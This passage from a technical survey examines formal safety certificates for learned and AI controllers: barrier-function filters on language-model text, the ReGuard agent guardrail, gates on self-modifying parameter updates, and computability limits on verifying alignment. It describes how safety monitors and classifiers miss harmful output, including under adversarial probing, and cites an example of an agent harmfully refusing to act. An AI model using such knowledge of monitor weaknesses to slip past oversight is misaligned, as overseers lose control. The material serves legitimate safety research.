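By the same calculation, showing a rate of one failure in a billion flight hours would take about three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 600 aircraft flying day and night would need 570 years. Certification at this level therefore has to rely mainly on evidence about how engineers designed, analysed and built the system. For a certified controller, that includes evidence for each premise of the proof.

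Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that even a formally verified component helps in practice only if engineers connect its guarantee to the requirements of the whole system. They list three unsolved problems that affect run-time monitors: whether the simplified description used in a proof matches the machine, how to combine proofs with test results, and how to keep a certification valid while the system changes. Their proposed design also uses a Simplex monitor and requires perception components to report "unknown" when their assumptions fail, so that the monitor does not treat a guess as a measurement.

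### Why small tracking errors do not validate a model

Months of close agreement between a machine and its model during normal operation test the model only for the states and commands that occur in that operation. The safety proof depends on what happens near the edge of the safe region under the backup controller.

Suppose the cart's track is level in the middle but slopes down towards its ends at 7 degrees, starting 0.35 metres from the centre. The model treats the whole track as level. While the learned controller moves the cart back and forth between -0.3 and 0.3 metres, every prediction is correct, and the e-value test would accept a tiny margin after 62 steps. Then the learned controller moves the cart slowly to 0.4 metres, and the backup controller takes over. Gravity accelerates the cart outwards at 1.2 metres per second squared, but the backup controller brakes at only 0.4, so the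 cart passes the end of the permitted track about 2.7 seconds later. The allowance that Trakas and colleagues make for unfamiliar states would prevent this failure only if the designer knew how abruptly a slope could begin.

Within the normal operating range, feedback can also hide a model error, because it is designed to keep deviations small whatever their cause. The adaptive controllers with drifting gains, for example, tracked their targets well until shortly before they became unstable.

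Tests are therefore more informative if they start near the edge of the safe region and use the backup controller. Each of the F-16's 1,670 test recoveries exercised the manoeuvre that pilots' lives would later depend on, which uneventful flights would not have done.

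## Can Lyapunov certificates be given for large AI models?

The methods described so far still apply when a language model steers a machine whose equations are known. The monitor's proof holds for any learned controller, including a language model that proposes accelerations for the cart. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, describes barrier filters that override a model's commands before they reach the machine.

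Certifying a language model's text or a software agent's actions on a website is harder, because someone must first define the state, the safe set and V. The table lists the closest candidates.

| Part | Cart | Text filter | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Position and velocity | The text so far | Everything the agent can affect, seen through a text description |
| Model | Equations of motion | Add the chosen token | A simulator |
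| Constraint set | Within 1 metre | Harmless texts, with a classifier as stand-in | Depends on the task, e.g. spending within a budget |
| Backup | Push towards the centre and brake | Stop, or delete unsent text | A learned recovery policy |
| V or h | A formula with a proof | The classifier's score | A learned estimate |

The model of text generation is exact, because adding a token (a word or part of one) to a text gives a known longer text. The safety limit is hard to state, though, because nobody has a formula for harm. For the cart, the limit of one metre was easy to state, but the equations were doubtful.

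### Filtering text with a classifier

Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, built a barrier filter for Llama 3 8B, an open language model. They wanted it to write only positive text, so they took h from RoBERTa, a smaller network that gives a text separate scores for positive, neutral and negative sentiment:

h = positive score - the larger of the other two

The filter removes every candidate token for which

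h(next) < (1 - α)·h(now)

and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If h is now 0.5, the next text must score at least 0.35 with α = 0.3 and at least 0.1 with α = 0.8. With α = 1, the filter becomes a plain blacklist that blocks a token only if the text would stop being positive. Miyaoka and Inoue report that the barrier condition achieved the goal with fewer interventions.

If the text starts out positive and every token passes, h stays positive, by the same argument as for the cart. But unlike the cart's filter, which always has the backup command available, this filter has no guarantee that any token will pass. RoBERTa was also trained to score whole texts, not unfinished ones. In *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, Miyaoka and Inoue (2025) acknowledge that it may misjudge a fragment such as "It is a", and that a perfect classifier is hard to build.

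Later filters change where the correction happens. *BarrierSteer* (2026) applies a barrier condition to the network's internal activations, using a classifier trained on them. *RBCBF* can go back to an earlier point in the text and regenerate from there, which is impossible for a physical system such as a moving cart.

### A theorem about the score

*Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* proves a more general result for a simplified language model in which the filter adjusts only the first token. In that model, any function that meets mild assumptions is a barrier function. According to *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), a toxicity classifier meets these assumptions for almost every choice of the network's weights. The theorem therefore does not distinguish good classifiers from bad ones, and would apply equally to one trained on mislabelled texts.

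Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, add a Lyapunov function to this simplified model. They want h to stay above a margin ε instead of merely above zero, and use

V = ln( h / (h - ε) )

which grows without limit as h falls towards ε. If V stays bounded, h can never reach the margin. Their filter makes V fall whenever h is below a target level, so in theory h never drops below that level or its starting value, whichever is lower.

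Singh and colleagues tested the method on a transformer with two tokens, each a point on a circle, with a margin of 0.1 and a target of 0.3. In 150 trials, the median closest approach to the boundary was 0.340, compared with 0.080 for an ordinary barrier filter. No trial crossed the boundary, but 1.3% broke the margin guaranteed by the theorem. They suspect this happened because the program updates its correction in steps, while the proof assumes continuous updates. They state that their guarantees apply to the model and the score, not to the behaviour of a deployed language model.

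They also show that if the filter uses a smooth approximation that differs from the real classifier by at most η, a margin larger than η covers the difference. A margin could also cover the classifier's errors in judging actual harm if somebody could bound those errors on every possible text, but no such bound exists.

Suppose 200 of 10,000 replies would be harmful and the classifier misses 10% of those. The filter stops 180 harmful replies, which is useful, but lets 20 through. The theorem still holds for those 20, because their scores never left the safe range. People who try to provoke harmful replies will look for ones the classifier misses, so the miss rate under attack can be much higher than in tests.

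### Guardrails for agents

When an agent acts in the world, refusing to continue may itself cause harm. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that declines to steer a car as it approaches an obstacle. The paper defines failure by outcomes instead of words. Its guardrail, ReGuard, is a language model with one billion parameters that reads a text description of the situation. Through trial and error in a simulator, ReGuard learns the safety value used in reachability analysis. It supplies both the monitor and the recovery actions.

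In one test, each guardrail steered a simulated car past obstacles by itself.

| Guardrail | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Same method, given the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's verdicts on single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Learning from long-term outcomes clearly helped, but a failure rate of 18.8% is far too high for a certificate. A filter guarantees safety only if its monitor blocks every action from which the fallback cannot recover, and ReGuard's monitor caught only 56% of these actions. Pandya and colleagues conclude that ReGuard overestimates its ability to recover. They also note that the method needs a simulator with reliable safety outcomes, which many agent tasks lack.

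In a second test, an agent had to bring a shopping cart under a $50 budget before checkout. ReGuard succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training.

### Certificates on parameter updates

A system that retrains itself loses its certificate with each update, because the proof covers only the old weights. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) studies a gate that accepts or rejects each proposed update. Over an endless series of updates, the probabilities of accepting an unsafe update should have a finite sum, so that risk doesn't keep accumulating, and the probabilities of accepting a safe one should have an infinite sum, so that improvement doesn't eventually stop.

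Scrivens argues that a classifier cannot do both if safe and unsafe updates overlap in the features it uses. Suppose safe updates score on average one standard deviation higher than unsafe ones, and the false-acceptance probabilities may add up to 1 over a million updates. Each probability must then be one in a million, so the acceptance threshold must be 4.75 standard deviations above the average score of unsafe updates. Only about 87 in a million safe updates score that high.

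The impossibility theorem covers risks that shrink like 1/n^p with p above 1, where n counts the updates. Scrivens acknowledges that a classifier can meet both conditions if the risk shrinks more slowly, for example like 1/(n·(ln n)²). The upper limit on accepted updates also keeps rising, from 33 in 10,000 updates to 87 in a million. So the result shows that strict classifier gates make improvement very slow, but it doesn't show that they must end it.

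The proposed alternative starts from parameters already proved safe. If the machine stays at least a distance m from every obstacle, and changing the parameters by one unit moves its path by at most L, then every set of parameters within

r = m / L

is also safe. The gate only has to measure the distance from the proved parameters.

This does not contradict the theorem, because the ball contains no unsafe updates and so the overlap assumption fails there. The ball test is itself a yes-or-no rule, and it succeeds because it uses a proof about the region. A classifier given the same distance as a feature could apply the same rule.

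### Does the ball contain useful changes?

Experiments in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) suggest that a single ball contains very few updates of the standard size. For a controller with 240 parameters that steers a simulated robot around obstacles, m was 0.326 and L about 44.6, so the radius r was 0.0073. The ball gate accepted all 500 random updates without an error, while all 18 classifier gates failed. But the updates it was tested on were about 30 times smaller than the standard ones. A typical standard update is 21 times as long as the radius, and the ball gate would accept fewer than one in a million of them.

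An accepted update is also not necessarily an improvement. When Scrivens searched for better parameters, a single ball allowed a gain of 2.95%. A chain of ten balls, with a new safety check and a new estimate of L for each, allowed 10.4%, but in the run reported in detail the margin m fell from 0.357 to 0.050. On a simulated robot arm with obstacles, one run in five accepted six unsafe updates out of 400 checks. The radius in these chains came from an estimated L, so safety isn't guaranteed if the estimate is too low. With a proved L, the radius shrank from 0.009 for 84 parameters to 0.00003 for 17,408.

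For language models, L is only an estimate. In a test on GPT-2, Scrivens counted a model as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below a limit. Perplexity has little to do with harm. The formula gave a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53. Unsafe updates appeared beyond 1.5 times the capped radius. Unless all of them were also beyond the uncapped radius, the uncapped ball would have contained unsafe models, and the estimate of L was too low.

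A larger test fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7.6 billion parameters, for 200 steps. The model passed every check when safety was measured with ten adversarial prompts. With 50 prompts, it failed 20 of 49 checks and ended up unsafe, with a score of 0.98. Scrivens says the experiment tests the mechanism, not whether the prompts capture safety. Even the mechanism is doubtful here, because the ten-prompt run calculated its radius from a margin of 1.0. If 0.98 counts as unsafe, the margin is at most 0.02 and the radius should be at least 50 times smaller.

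### Does computability theory rule certificates out?

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no algorithm can certify a truly general AI. The argument starts from Rice's theorem of 1953. For any program P, we can build a new program that runs P and then, if P finishes, does something unsafe. The new program is safe exactly when P runs forever. A checker that always gave the right answer would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

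A 1950 theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot implies that limiting the question to finite computers does not help if one certificate has to cover all of them. Gumbau Mezquita then applies Rice's theorem to the property of staying safe after the next self-modification, and concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can be certified to stay safe.

These theorems rule out an algorithm that answers correctly for every program, but the safety of a particular program may still be provable, and engineers can decline to run any program they cannot prove safe. Similarly, α,β-CROWN returns "unknown" when it can neither prove nor disprove a property. Gumbau Mezquita grants that exhaustive search can in principle settle the safety of a fixed finite system, that a system nobody can verify may still be safe, and that limiting self-modification to a few permitted changes can avoid the theorem.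 One such limit is to keep the parameters inside a ball where safety has been proved.

Another claim in the paper is that any checker that finishes in finite time can examine only finitely many inputs, so it can always miss unsafe behaviour on the others. This is true of testing but not of proof. The cart's certificate covers infinitely many states with a few lines of algebra because it uses the equations instead of sampled behaviour.

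For a language model, size is the more immediate obstacle. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can produce 10^5000 different texts of 1,000 tokens, too many for any computer to check. A proof would have to use the network's structure, but verifiers can already run out of time on controllers with a few hundred neurons.

### Is control theory the right tool for alignment?

Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that formal control theory should be central to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Tests and deliberate attacks provide evidence about the conditions tested but prove nothing about others. A control analysis requires engineers to state what they can measure, what they can change and how large the disturbances may be. Perrier also divides AI systems into ten layers, from hardware to society, to show where safeguards interact. For example, poor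 training data can undermine a good output filter.

Perrier illustrates the approach with a small model of training:

w(t+1) = w(t) - u(t) + noise
y(t) = c·w(t) + noise

Here w is the list of network weights, u is the training update, and y is a safety score. If c is known, standard methods give the updates that keep y near its target. Perrier says the main objection is that such control is infeasible for real models, and replies that stochastic control can represent the uncertainty.

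The reply only partly answers the objection. Stochastic control still needs a model of how the weights affect the score and how the noise behaves. Treating the score as a fixed weighted sum of the weights is only an approximation for a real language model, and nobody knows how far it can be trusted. Without a bound on the control model's error, like the one in the cart's proof, control theory can help frame the questions but cannot provide a guarantee.

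Some parts of an agent's environment have exact models. For example, a bank balance falls by the price of each purchase, so a payment system that refuses any order above the remaining budget prevents overspending, whatever the agent proposes. This check needs no classifier or learned value function, but it doesn't stop harmful purchases that the budget allows.
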